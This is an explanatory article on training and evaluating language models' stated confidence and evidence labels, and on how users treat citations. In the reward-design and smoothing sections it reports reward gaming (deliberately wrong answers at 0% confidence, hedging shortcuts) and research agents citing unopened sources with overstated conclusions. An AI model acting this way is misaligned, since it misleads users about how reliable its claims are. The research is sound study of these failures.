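Suppose the freelancer now writes a short article about the new ethics code. She has seen claim 3, the 93% vote, only in SPJ Colorado's announcement, so she attributes it: "The society approved the revised code with 93% of votes in favor, according to its Colorado chapter." Readers can tell from the word "chapter" that the source is in a position to know but isn't an outside observer.

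She replaces claim 7, that the society wrote its first code in 1926, with what she found: "The society adopted its first code in 1926, borrowing the text from the American Society of Newspaper Editors." She can state this as fact because the evidence comes from the society's own history and she knows of nobody who disputes it.

She holds claim 4, that the code bars journalists from publishing articles drafted by AI, because she can read the approved text online in ten minutes. Writing that the code "reportedly" bars such articles would pass on a claim that is probably false. After reading the text, she can quote the relevant rule and attribute it to the code. If the society's website is down and her editor can't wait, she can write, "A draft that CJR described in August did not bar articles drafted by AI. The society has since approved a final version, which may differ."

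## Training a model to grade its own claims

The freelancer in the SPJ example had to trace each claim before she could grade it. An assistant that graded its own claims would save her much of that work. Most assistants already give a grade on request, but the grade comes from the same process as the rest of the answer and may have little to do with whether the claim is true. Researchers are trying to make these grades more reliable through training.

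### What a self-given grade could mean

A model could grade a claim with a probability, such as a 90% chance that the claim is true. It could instead describe the evidence behind the claim, labeling it "remembered" if it came from training, "read" if it came from a retrieved page, or "inferred" if the model worked it out from other claims. It could also give both, as in these invented grades for three claims in the SPJ answer.

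| Claim | Probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3: 93% of votes favored the revised code | 96% | Read in SPJ Colorado's announcement |
| 4: The code bars publishing articles drafted by AI | 55% | Inferred from the ethics committee's concern about public trust |
| 7: The society wrote its first code in 1926 | 90% | Remembered |

The two columns correspond roughly to the two scales of the Admiralty Code. The probability resembles the number for information credibility, except that a 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, and a model can state 99% without such confirmation. The description of the evidence resembles the letter for source reliability, but it names only the kind of source, not how reliable it is. Testers would have to add that rating, for instance by measuring how often claims based on each kind of source are true. They might find that 97% of an assistant's "read"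 claims are true and 88% of its "remembered" ones.

The freelancer would benefit from having both the probability and the word "remembered". Claim 7 is false, but its 90% grade is not necessarily wrong, since one in ten claims with that grade should be false. She can tell from "remembered" that the assistant found no page to support the claim. Most research so far has been about the probability.

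### Why the reward matters

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0, so a guess with a one-in-fifty chance of being right scores higher on average (0.02) than "I don't know". *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring encourages overconfident guessing. It also doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

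The remedy comes from weather forecasting. Suppose a model states confidence q in a claim, and count the outcome as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score, named after the author of a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the squared difference between q and the outcome. If the claim has probability p of being true, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

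For a given claim, the model can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when q equals p, so stating the true probability is always best. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

Some penalties that look sensible are not proper. The table gives average penalties for a claim with a 70% chance of being true. The absolute penalty is the distance between q and the outcome. The logarithmic penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

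| Stated confidence | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

Under the absolute penalty, the model does best by claiming certainty. The other two penalties are proper, meaning that the model does best by reporting its actual confidence, but the logarithmic one penalizes confident errors much more severely.

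### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

A model trained only on the squared penalty could cheat by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which costs nothing. Damani and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the usual reward for correctness:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. If the model states its true probability p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which simplifies to p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49, one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, and a deliberately wrong one earns nothing. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and stating the right confidence in it.

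This doesn't work with the logarithmic penalty. A model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average by giving it, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The wrong answer earns more whenever the best one has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper rule, whose penalty has a maximum, avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

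The researchers tested their method, RLCR, on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score. Software then compared the answer with the answer key and calculated the reward.

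Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence. The ranking score, which researchers call AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The last three columns average six other question sets, covering trivia, common sense, mathematics and science.

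| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 7 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |

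Training for correctness alone left the model's stated confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR gave almost the same accuracy with far better confidence figures. It also beat the baseline that needed a second model.

The reward improved calibration more than the instruction to analyze uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues gave the correctness-only model the same instruction, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 3 to 9 points.

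The software accepted only exact matches with the answer key, so the model learned to predict whether its answer would match the key, which is slightly different from predicting whether the answer was true. Errors in a key could teach a model to doubt correct answers.

Earlier researchers had tried parts of this approach. Damani and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, and a 2024 method that used the Brier score as a reward but had no separate reward for correctness.

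### Scoring each sentence of a long answer

RLCR gives one number per answer, which helps little when an answer mixes true and false claims, as the SPJ one does. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to add a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on 80% of a collection of 7,919 people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about.

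One version of the training works as follows:

1. The model learns the format by imitating answers that already have scores.
2. It writes several answers about a subject, with a score after each sentence.
3. A fact-checking model compares each sentence with the top ten Google results for the subject and rates its accuracy from 0 to 10.
4. The reward is higher the closer the model's scores are to the fact-checker's ratings. It uses the logarithmic penalty, so a true sentence with a score of 9 costs about 0.11 and one with a score of 1 costs about 2.3.
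5. Training reinforces answers that earned more than the average for that subject.

The last step uses an algorithm called GRPO. A version that needs less compute uses DPO instead, which trains the model to prefer a text with the fact-checker's ratings over the same text with random wrong scores.

The confidence reward doesn't penalize a false sentence if the model gives it a low confidence score, so in principle a model could write nonsense and score it 0. Zhang and colleagues added smaller rewards for qualities such as informativeness and found that training preserved the answers' length and accuracy.

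GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the facts for DPO and for the final tests. It would have been too expensive to run during GRPO, so a copy of the model being trained did the checking instead. The copy was given search results, so it had evidence that the model lacked when writing its claims.

The table shows the results for Llama when each method scored the same fixed texts. Only the first subject set is exactly like the training data. The second contains biographies, and the third covers people, cities, films and companies. Rank correlation measures how well the scores order sentences by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

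| Method | Chatbot subjects: calibration error | Rank correlation | Biographies: calibration error | Rank correlation | Mixed subjects: calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 6.0 | 0.09 | 24.1 | 0.01 | 23.7 | 0.05 |
| LUQ, which compares repeated answers | 21.5 | 0.57 | 29.5 | 0.64 | 23.2 | 0.63 |
| Imitation only | 15.2 | 0.51 | 25.8 | 0.56 | 25.9 | 0.53 |
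| LoVeC with GRPO | 2.5 | 0.57 | 4.2 | 0.65 | 6.2 | 0.63 |
| LoVeC with DPO | 5.0 | 0.60 | 7.3 | 0.66 | 1.7 | 0.63 |

LoVeC was far better calibrated than LUQ, the strongest earlier method, but ordered the sentences only slightly better. The calibration comparison was uneven, because LoVeC learned from truth ratings and LUQ did not. LoVeC's clearest practical advantage is speed. It was 20 times faster than LUQ in one test, because it produces its scores along with the answer and needs no repeated sampling. Combining the two methods raised the correlation by about 5 points on average, so neither makes the other redundant.

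A score for a whole sentence can be ambiguous. The fact-checker rates by degree, so a 6 might mean that the sentence has a 60% chance of being true or that about 60% of its content is true. The freelancer would want a separate score for each claim, which would require splitting the sentence into claims first.

### Confidence that stays near the top

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces, and many models rarely produce low confidence ratings. For *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open models that reason at length before answering. Fewer than 5% of the answers had confidence ratings below 50%, and even most wrong answers had high ratings.

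Wang and colleagues prove that the training pressure on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. If a model states 95% in 98 of 100 attempts, all the other values together appear in only two, so training provides almost no information about how well they would have done. When the researchers trained one of the models with RLCR, its calibration error fell but its ranking score did not improve. The model had mainly shifted between a few high values until its average confidence was about right. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

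CalibSFT adds a round of imitation training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average target across all 50 answers matches the success rate of 60%. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for every target value. It learns only the confidence figure from wrong answers, so that it doesn't copy their faulty reasoning.

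Starting from CalibSFT improved all five reinforcement-learning methods the researchers tried. On mathematics, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 points and its ranking score rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Average accuracy across the five methods rose slightly.

In the same paper, RLCR with CalibSFT had a calibration error of 15.9 points on mathematics when it expressed confidence as "low", "medium" or "high", nearly twice its error with whole percentages. Its ranking score was also lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.86. People may still find words easier to use, but a developer could train a model on percentages and convert them to words afterwards.

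### Flagging doubt during an answer

A confidence figure at the end of an answer comes too late to change it. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to express doubt in two ways. One was a confidence figure at the end, trained with a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's. Calibration error fell from 38 to 5 points, and accuracy rose slightly. The share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%.

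They also trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without a marker and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a marker and earned 0 with one. If a model has probability p of being right, it scores 7p − 2 on average without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher average score when p is below about 57%. The developer sets this threshold by choosing the points, and a service for doctors could raise it by deducting more points for unmarked errors.

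Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but part of that gain may have come from the model completing the required answer line more often. It did so only 59% of the time before training and almost 100% of the time afterwards.

A marker can also trigger a search, so that the assistant looks for evidence before it answers. That would be more useful to the freelancer than a low score on a finished claim, if the search finds a good page.

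### How much is possible without training

Users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The ranking scores were 0.96 and 0.94, far higher than those of the small models in the training experiments. However, the two models made only nine and eight errors, so a few different answers could have changed these scores considerably.

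The wording of the request also affected the confidence figures. When the researchers reworded it but kept the answers the same, the figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who checks everything below 80% would therefore check a somewhat different list depending on how she asked. In a further test with 100 claims from short biographies, confidence averaged 92% for supported claims and still 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted.

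Meyer and colleagues also found several correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. Fixing these errors and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%. A model that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if that answer is marked wrong, so some reports of overconfidence may partly reflect faulty keys.

Smaller models are much worse at grading their own claims if they haven't been trained to do it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) that gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

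One explanation is that a model tends to accept whatever claim it is given when it has little information on the subject. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that might assign 60% confidence to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980" and also to "Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1990". The claims can't both be true, so the two figures should add up to no more than 100%. In the paper's method, DINCO, the model generates rival claims and rates each one separately, and its confidence in the original claim is then divided by the sum of all the ratings. Here, 60% becomes 50%. If five different years each got 60%, it would become 20%.

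DINCO averages the result with a measure of agreement between repeated answers. Its calibration error was 5.5 to 9.2 points lower than the best rival method's, depending on the question set, and it did better with 10 calls to the model than repeated answers alone did with 100. A user can try a rough version by hand. The freelancer could ask in one conversation how likely it is that the society wrote its 1926 code, and in another how likely it is that the society borrowed it. Because the two claims conflict, high figures for both would show that neither is very reliable.

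Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found that rephrasing statements also improves calibration. They averaged the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers over five wordings of each statement. This cut one 9-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 11.4 to 3.4 points. The method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

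### Is stated confidence only learned phrasing?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) object in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model asked about its confidence only produces more text. In their view, it has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they express it. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and argue for a different kind of model, but their objection still deserves an answer.

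That description fits a model that has only learned to imitate text. It fits less well after training that rewards the model for matching its stated confidence to its results, because phrasing that doesn't predict errors then gets less reward. Guo and colleagues also examined their model's internal state at the point where it produces the confidence figure. Before training, that state already contained some information related to confidence, but the model tended to give high figures for both right and wrong answers. Training mainly changed how the last layers turned that information into a number.

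However, a model might learn a shortcut. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the example of always hedging when a question mentions something rare. This would improve the scores in most tests, since models make more errors about obscure subjects. It would also help users, except when they asked about an obscure subject the model had learned well or a famous one it had wrong. To detect the shortcut, testers could compare the model's grades on two groups of equally obscure questions, one it usually gets right and one it usually gets wrong. If the grades don't differ, the model is probably reacting to obscurity.

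### Does calibration carry over to new subjects?

RLCR's calibration carries over only partly to new kinds of questions. Its calibration error was 3 points on the kind of question it had trained on and 21 on the six other sets. The 21-point error was still about half the base model's, so the training helped. But if the errors lean towards overconfidence, an average gap of 21 points means that a claim given 80% confidence might be true only about 59% of the time. The chance of error would then be 41% instead of 20%, which would double the value of checking the claim.

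LoVeC seems to have generalized better, but its test topics were closer to its training data. All three sets consisted of requests to describe people, places or things, so they provide little evidence about how LoVeC would score the sentences of a legal memo.

Extra training can also make a model less accurate on other subjects. Damani and colleagues added a short round of imitation before RLCR training on mathematics. This produced their best calibration, both on mathematics and elsewhere, but accuracy on other subjects was 44%, compared with 51% for RLCR alone. CalibSFT also begins with imitation, but it didn't reduce average accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests.

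A model trained to grade its own claims may still give inconsistent confidence scores on questions unlike those it was trained on. When Damani and colleagues added up the RLCR model's confidence in competing answers to the same question, the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other datasets.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Yona and colleagues point out that a model that is right 60% of the time could give every answer 60% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check. The untrained model in the LoVeC experiment had a similar problem on the chatbot subjects. Its calibration error was only 6 points, but its scores barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones (the rank correlation was 0.09).

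The squared penalty does discourage this. Giving every claim 60% results in an average penalty of 0.24. If the model could instead give 90% to half its claims and 30% to the other half, and both figures were accurate, the average penalty would be 0.15. Informative grades therefore earn a higher reward, but the model can produce them only if it has some information about which claims are wrong and tries enough different values in training.

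Yona and colleagues doubt that models have enough of this information. The ranking scores they collected for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and a ranking score of 0.71. Reducing its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers meant discarding 52% of the right answers. With a ranking score of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Meyer and colleagues' two models scored around 0.95, but on trivia questions that they mostly answered correctly. We don't yet know whether they would do as well on obscure facts.

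A weak ranking is less of a problem if the assistant shows doubtful claims with their grades instead of withholding them. The user then still gets all the right answers and can focus on checking the claims with low grades. She would still miss some false claims that the model had graded highly.

### When stated doubt and internal doubt differ

A model that gives five different answers to a question in five attempts is internally uncertain, even if it states each one with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call a model's expressions of uncertainty faithful when they match this internal uncertainty. "I am confident" should then mean that the model would probably give the same answer again.

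A model's stated confidence is often unfaithful to its internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from LoVeC's) compared stated confidence with internal probabilities in 30 open models. On classification tasks, the average correlation between the two for individual questions was only 0.135. Models further trained to follow instructions, as assistants are, had a calibration error of 29 points, compared with 19 for base models. Criticizing or praising a model before the question could raise its stated confidence without bringing that confidence closer to the internal probability.

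In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to express their uncertainty faithfully without telling them which answers were true. For each of 5,654 questions, a model gave ten answers. Software estimated how often the other answers agreed with each one and added a matching phrase, such as "likely" for 55% to 70% agreement or "very likely" for 80% to 90%. The model then trained on these reworded answers.

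Training raised one model's score for matching its wording to its internal confidence from 0.52 to 0.78, on a scale where 0.5 means the two are unrelated and 1 is a perfect match. Asking the model to express uncertainty had produced a score of only 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training one model then took about two and a half hours on a single chip.

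Some of the results sound odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the model answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. This accurately reflects that the model names Elsley only occasionally, but a user would probably prefer "I don't know", perhaps followed by the leading candidates.

Faithfulness is easier to train than accuracy because nobody has to check any facts, but it doesn't ensure that claims are true. If an assistant wrongly but consistently repeats that the society wrote its 1926 code, a faithful grade for claim 7 would be "certain". Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and acknowledge that only better knowledge will remove them. The training examples can also go out of date. If a model later learns a fact that it once gave inconsistent answers about, training on the old example would teach it to express unwarranted doubt.

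A mismatch between stated and internal confidence matters to a user only if the internal confidence is the better guide to the truth, and sometimes it isn't. When Damani and colleagues trained a model for correctness alone, the probability of the words in its answer was a poor measure of confidence, with a calibration error of 36 points on HotpotQA, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. Stated confidence that matched this probability would have been faithful but badly overconfident. Calibration and ranking therefore matter more than faithfulness to a user deciding whether to rely on a claim. Faithfulness is most useful for detecting unstable guesses.

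### Training a model to label its evidence

An evidence label could show the freelancer where to look, which a probability doesn't do. These labels are easiest to produce when the assistant has retrieved a page. A developer can require the model to copy a supporting passage and reward it only if the passage appears on the page word for word, which simple software can check. The reward must also depend on whether the passage supports the claim, or the model could earn it with any accurate but irrelevant quotation. Judging support is harder and usually requires a person or another model.

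When a model makes a claim from its training, it has no retrieved page to quote. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to teach a model to name the training document instead. They gave each document an identifier, trained the model to associate the identifier with the document's contents, and then trained it to cite the identifier when it answered a question. The method worked on artificial data.

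Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved on to real text, including Wikipedia and pages collected from the web. They trained two small models to produce facts from a document's identifier and the identifier from a fact. This improved citation precision on every task, by up to 30.2 percentage points over a simpler method. Precision was still rising when the extra training material reached 16 times the length of the original text. Adding that much material is manageable for an experiment but would be very expensive for everything a commercial model is trained on.

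A document name produced this way is still a prediction. Vandeventer and colleagues distinguish attribution, which estimates what influenced an output, from a provenance record, which can be looked up. A date that appears in a thousand training documents has no single source in the model, so the named document may be one of many that contain it. A checker can still use the name as a lead.

| Label | What a checker can establish | What stays open |
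|---|---|---|
| Read, with a quotation | The words are on the page | Whether the page is right and current |
| Remembered, with a named document | The document exists and contains the claim | Whether the model learned the claim there, and whether the document is right |
| Inferred, with the reasons listed | The reasons are true and support the claim | Whether the model reached the claim that way |

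On inferred claims, Vandeventer and colleagues cite research by Turpin and colleagues in which models' step-by-step explanations misrepresented what had influenced their answers. Good reasons can still justify a claim, however the model arrived at it, but they don't show how the model would handle the next question.

The software around an assistant can check some of these labels without relying on the model. It keeps a record of the pages the assistant retrieved, so it can reject a "read" label if the page isn't in the record or the quotation isn't on the page.

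Developers should also train the label against the retrieval record and the probability against whether the claim is true. If both were trained against the same standard, they could stop varying independently, as the letters and numbers did when army officers rated most reports B2. A model might learn to assign a 95% probability to every claim with a quotation, even when the quotation comes from an April Fool's story.

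Suppose the assistant had labeled claim 7 "90%, remembered, from the society's history of its code". The 90% would have given the freelancer little reason to suspect an error, but if she had opened the history, she would have found the error.

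## Checking a model's grades, and what users do with them

When an assistant grades its own claims, somebody has to check the grades too. If the grade is a stated reason, such as "read on this page", a user can check it for a single claim by opening the page. To check a probability such as 90%, somebody has to check many claims with that grade and count the errors, because about one in ten will be false even if the grade is accurate.

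### Checking a stated reason

"Read on this page" implies both that the page supports the claim and that the assistant read it. The user can check the first by opening the page, but the second depends on what the software did. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined the activity logs of two assistants that had each written 65 research reports using web search. GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from excerpts in its search results, which had a median length of 585 characters.

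An excerpt that short can support a claim but omit a condition that appears further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues use "smoothing" for conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents warrant. They had a language model score the main conclusions of reports from seven systems on a scale from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Depending on the system and the set of questions, 23% to 93% of conclusions scored 3 or more, the level the researchers consider materially misleading. These rates are rough, because a human annotator who checked a sample of the scores of 3 or more agreed with only 62% of them.

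The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet the full text of the documents they had cited and told them to match each conclusion to the evidence. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone lowered these shares nearly as much.

A "read" label, which the software can check against its own log, should distinguish pages the assistant opened from pages it saw only as search results. A user who checks the label should also look for conditions the answer left out.

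### How many claims to check

Suppose a developer states that 95% of an assistant's grade-A claims are true, but the real share is 85%. A user who relies on the grade then gets three times as many false claims as she expects. If she checks 20 grade-A claims and accepts the grade when she finds at most one error, she will accept this faulty grade about 18% of the time. With the same test, she would reject an accurate grade about 26% of the time. Larger samples make both mistakes less likely.

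| Claims checked | Most errors allowed | Chance that the faulty grade passes | Chance that an accurate grade fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 4 | 11% | 10% |
| 100 | 9 | 5.5% | 3% |

Checking 100 claims at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours. The freelancer in the SPJ example, who values ten minutes at £5, would spend £500 worth of time, as much as the larger of her two jobs was worth. Smaller faults take more work to find. If the real share were 92%, testers would need about 700 claims to keep both mistakes near 5%. They would also need a new sample for each grade and each version of the model.

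Claims from the same answer may share an error, so 100 claims from ten answers are weaker evidence than one claim from each of 100 answers. Testers also have to decide how to count claims they can't confirm or refute. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from short biographies and found evidence for 83, evidence against five, and too little evidence to judge the other 12. If all 100 had been grade-A claims, the grade would pass the test in the table if only the five contradicted claims counted as errors, but fail if the 12 undecided claims also counted, for a total of 17. Errors in the answer key can also distort the count, as they did in the same researchers' trivia test.

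### Who could check, and how a developer could cheat

Users could pool their checks. If 100 users each reported the result of one check, their sample would be as large as the largest test in the table. But they would have to report confirmations as well as errors, and choose claims at random, because people tend to check what they already doubt, which makes an assistant look worse than it is. A developer could inflate the result by filling answers with trivial grade-A claims. If it added two trivial, true claims for every serious one, 85% accuracy on the serious claims would look like 95%. Counting only informative claims, as Jiang and colleagues proposed for biographies, would remove most of this advantage.

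Outside testers can draw a proper sample and take their time, but a developer may recognize them. The developer could prepare a model for their published questions, and could also give their accounts a version that searches more thoroughly. Testers can make themselves harder to recognize by using ordinary customer accounts.

The developer has the best data, including real questions and a log of the pages the assistant opened, but it also has the most to gain from a good result. A faulty grade passes the 20-claim test 18% of the time, but a developer that ran the test five times and published the best result would have a 62% chance of a pass. With five runs of the 100-claim test, the chance would still be about 25%. The developer could also drop the claims it couldn't settle, or stop checking once the results looked good. Announcing the sample size and the rules in advance would make these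 practices easier to detect.

A developer could fool all three groups by giving almost no claims an A. Those few A grades might be accurate, but they would hardly help anyone, so testers should also publish the share of claims that receive each grade.

Combining outside testing with users' error reports would probably work best. An outside tester could pick conversations at random from the developer's records, with private details removed, and check the graded claims in them. The tester could then use the error reports to help choose which subjects to test next.

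### A graded assessment with an unread source

A public research log dated March 13, 2026, from a project on standards for AI-assisted writing, contains an example of a grade that a reader can check. The project used AI to assess claims and graded its verdicts using terms from ICD 203, the American directive on analytic standards. One claim was that ICD 203 itself has nine tradecraft standards, including "visual integrity", and a seven-point probability scale from "remote" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%).

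According to the log, the claim had the right structure but two wrong labels: "visual integrity" should have been "effective visual information", and "remote", which was not an ICD 203 term, should have been "almost no chance". The verdict's grade was "likely (55–80%)", with high confidence.

The first correction is right, but the second is wrong. ODNI's directive lists "remote" as an alternative term for the 1–5% band and also uses the word in the paragraph above the table of terms. The original claim did mix ODNI's two sets of terms, but the log doesn't mention that flaw.

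The log also contains the likely cause. Its entry for the directive, *DNI.gov ICD 203 Page* (2026), labels the document definitive but includes a note that the PDF "could not be read directly". A search for a copy on another site found nothing. The assessment relied instead on a page about objectivity from ODNI's website and a synthesis of secondary sources. If those sources gave only the first row of terms, "remote" would have looked like a mistake.

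This one error doesn't discredit the probability, because 20% to 45% of verdicts with that grade can be expected to be wrong. The high confidence was unjustified from the start because the assessment did not use the most important source. A reader could have discovered this before knowing about the error, because the project openly recorded the failed attempt. But the summary rated the reliability of the sources it did use as high or medium-high, which gave her little reason to look further.

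### How often people open citations

Most people rarely open the sources an AI answer cites. The best evidence comes from the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to share them, analyzed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. They clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

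The 1% figure may be slightly too low. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) explains that the researchers reran the searches in April and collected at most three cited links per summary, so they could have missed some clicks. The figure also includes many searches where nothing important depended on the answer.

People report more clicking in surveys. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports how often people in 27 markets said they click through from chatbots to the original news source. Of all respondents, 4% answered "always" or "often", which is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a study by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, based on an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in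 the UK. In that study, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview. The association has an interest in showing that AI keeps readers away from its members' websites.

The surveys count people, whereas the browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues count visits, and someone who opens a source twice a week may say they do so often. People may also overestimate how often they have checked sources or will check them. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of respondents in six countries said they consistently click the sources in AI search answers, which is hard to reconcile with a click on 1% of visits.

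Even people whose task is to judge an answer open few of its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine assistants, but didn't mention the references to them. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet the students held the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. Scientists may click more. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users of one research tool clicked links on at least 15% of its reports. A click isn't always a sign of doubt, since with another tool, users clicked more often on reports that a language model had rated as high quality.

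Many users question the assistant instead. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 98,007 saved conversations. Of the 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. The data could not show whether anyone also opened a page.

Nearly 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. The real gap was probably smaller, because saved conversations can lose their links. Without a link, a phrase like "according to the official notice" sounds like a citation but gives the user nothing to check.

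Users can reasonably leave most sources unopened, since most checks aren't worth the effort. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study with 192 participants, people described trusting an assistant less when a question was important. Chatbot users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click through to verify the news.

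### Citations that raise trust without supporting the claim

Citations can persuade people who never open them. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, such as gun control and adult vaccines. Reference links made people trust an answer more and made them more willing to share it. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

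In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. One citation raised trust as much as five did. Participants trusted answers with random citations, taken from other people's questions, less than answers with relevant ones.

Participants could check a citation by holding the mouse over its number to see the web address, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. When they checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking therefore seems to cancel the benefit of a random citation, although the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with. Random addresses were easy to recognize as irrelevant, which may explain why Li and Aral found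 no difference with their invalid links.

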